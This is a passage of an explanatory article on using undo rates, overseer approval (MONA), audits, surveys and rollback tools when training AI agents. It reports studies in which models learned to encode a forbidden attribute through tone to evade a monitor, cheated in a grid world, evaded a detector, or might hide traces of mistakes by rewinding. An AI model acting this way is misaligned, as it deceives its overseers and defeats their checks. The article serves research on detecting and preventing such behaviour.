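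Removing the incentive to manipulate something does not guarantee that it will stay unchanged. The researchers also tested their method on a simulated article recommender whose users became more interested in any topic they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, because accurate recommendations kept showing people the same topics. Similarly, an assistant might learn to write longer reports because users want them, and users would then miss more of its mistakes even though training never rewarded that.

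### Approving a step before its outcome

An agent that works in many steps can prevent later reversals by preparing for them early. It might, for example, combine ten changes into one that users can only undo as a whole. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early step with the rewards that follow. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this credit. For step i of a task with T steps, the two methods maximise

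ordinary: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. Combining the ten changes would earn it nothing extra unless the overseer thought that was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor rarely penalised. It described an applicant's finances favourably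 if she was Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left if she was English. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

An undo cannot serve as MONA's approval, because the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested an approval that broke this rule. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result to approve or disapprove of the rewritten application. The model soon went back to hiding nationality in the application's tone. An approval based on undo would similarly reward an assistant for anything that stopped users from undoing its work. To follow MONA, an overseer would have to read each proposed change and predict whether the user would be better off with it.

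This conflicts with the hindsight training of Liang and colleagues, which shows people a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help with flattery in a single answer, but consider foresight safer for future models with superhuman abilities. The risk of hindsight training depends largely on whether the assistant can influence the outcome that people judge. A shopping chatbot cannot change a television's resolution, but an agent with access to a user's files may be able to change what the user finds there a week later, and hindsight training would then reward it for hiding what it had done.

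MONA prevents an agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and patch. The quality of the overseer also matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With MONA and the best overseer that had to learn from examples, it still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer ones might have done better.

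MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. An assistant can hide a wrong figure in a single edit, and an overseer who misses it will approve the edit. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which would mean more reviews for an agent that rewrites whole files at once.

### Measuring regret that users did not log

Developers can use independent measurements to check whether fewer reversals mean fewer mistakes, whatever reward they use. For example, they can audit a random sample of edits, as they would to estimate q. Reviewers should see exactly what changed, without the assistant's summary, and should not know which version of the assistant made the edit or whether the user undid it.

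In a hypothetical example, the undo rate falls from 10% to 5% after an update, but the audit finds faults in 12% of edits both before and after.

| Share of all edits | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Users undid the edit | 10% | 5% |
| Users undid an edit with a fault | 9% | 4% |
| Reviewers found a fault | 12% | 12% |
| Users kept an edit with a fault | 3% | 8% |

The assistant makes as many mistakes as before, but users now undo a third of the faulty edits instead of three-quarters, so they keep nearly three times as many. Someone who looked only at the undo rate would conclude that the assistant makes half as many mistakes.

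The breakdown in the second row is essential because the undo rate could also have dropped from 10% to 5% without the update doing any harm. If undos of faulty edits had stayed at 4% of all edits while false alarms fell from 6% to 1%, users would have kept the same number of faulty edits as before.

The audit also has to be large enough. With 1,000 edits from each version, the difference between the two fault rates has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a fall by half, from 12% to 6%. With 100 edits from each version, the margin is about 9 points, which is too large to rule that out. At ten minutes per review, checking 1,000 edits takes about 167 hours.

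Reviewers miss errors too, so the sample should include planted errors to measure how many they catch. If an update makes mistakes harder for everyone to see, reviewers will also catch fewer of the planted errors, provided these resemble the assistant's own. A developer should also keep some audit results out of training. Otherwise the assistant could learn to evade the audit, as an agent learned to evade Uesato and colleagues' detector.

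Reviewers can recognise a wrong figure, but they may not know whether a user regrets sending a message to a relative. To find out, the developer can survey a random sample of users a few weeks later, whether or not they reversed anything. The survey should remind users what the assistant did and ask whether they wish it had not done it.

Low response rates limit what developers can learn from such a survey. If 40% of users reply and 12% of those report regret, the true rate could be from about 5% to 65%, depending on how many of the other users have regrets. Comparing two versions is easier. If the developer assigns users to them at random, missing replies may distort both results in a similar way, although a version that drives dissatisfied users away would still look better than it is.

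Comparing the survey with the audit can also help explain a falling undo rate. If audited faults and later regret fall too, the assistant has probably improved. If faults fall but regret does not, the assistant may be doing accurate work that people did not want. Persuasion can distort both measures. An assistant that convinces users that a bad decision was a good one can lower the regret they report, and reviewers who don't know the user's circumstances may not recognise the decision as bad.

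### Keeping undo cheap and outside the model's control

Ordinary software can limit the assistant's influence over both q and c. It can compare the user's files before and after each action and list what changed, so users don't have to rely on the assistant's account. It can also save a restore point before each action in storage the assistant cannot alter. A rewind would then also undo changes made through shell commands, as long as the restore point covered all the files those commands could reach.

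*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for restoring something exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. An audit log may meet only the first requirement. The paper sorts actions into five classes, and the table shows its classification of 536 tools that AI agents can use.

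| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading from a database | 333 |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Committing code with Git | 31 |
| R2 | Reaching an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | 18 |
| R3 | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Resetting files staged for a commit | 39 |
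| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Running a query that changes a database | 115 |

By this count, more than half of the tools that change anything make irreversible changes, but the labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The new ratings matched the draft labels in only 75 cases and were more severe in 67.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when a person keeps working after the agent acts. Restoring the whole file removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's later work in every test. Merging the versions preserved that work if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, but the software had to leave the file unchanged if both had changed the same line. In Git, a standard undo command removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place.

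Undoing an edit tends to get harder as people build on it, even if the assistant does nothing to discourage undoing. A low undo rate for old edits could reflect this difficulty, and restore points that preserve later work would make the rate more informative.

Software can also ask for permission before taking an action that is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi's system does this by default for classes R2 to R4. On records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Frequent requests may lead users to approve actions without reading them, which would lower q again. The researchers say their evidence does not show that the system reduces harm in real use.

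Restore points cannot undo a payment or a sent email, and restoring an agent can even repeat one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how, after a restore, an agent may write a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the server treats as new. One study it reviews demonstrated a double payment. To prevent this, the software needs a record of the effects that have already reached the outside world.

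Researchers have built many rollback methods but know little about how well they work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, counts 27 that deal with rollback and none that measure recovery. Some systems also let the agent decide when to roll back. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's files and conversation together and keeps notes from the failed attempt, but *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) observes that AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to start the recovery. An agent that rewinds before the user looks may have repaired a mistake or removed the traces of one, and a reviewer could find out which from a log of rewinds that the agent cannot edit.

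Rollback can also be part of the training itself. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, have an agent estimate Φ(s, a), the probability that it will return to state s within a set number of steps after taking action a. They then reduce its reward to

r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ(s, a)),

so that actions with no way back cost more. With λ = 2, the penalty is 0.2 for an action that the agent can reverse 90% of the time, and 1.8 for one that it can reverse 10% of the time. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the program also puts the agent back where it was before.

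In a grid world where the agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average score by 55%. In another, where the agent drives a taxi, illegal actions fell by at least 99.9% and the score rose by 65.7%. When the researchers removed parts of the method in turn, they found that rollback produced most of the benefit.

A similar penalty could discourage an assistant from making its changes hard to undo, whereas a reward for low undo rates encourages it to do so. But Φ measures whether the agent itself gets back to an earlier state, and the developer of an assistant would have to measure whether the user can get back and how much effort that takes. Going back in these grid worlds is also effortless and complete, while a customer who has read a mistaken email will still remember it after the agent deletes its copy.
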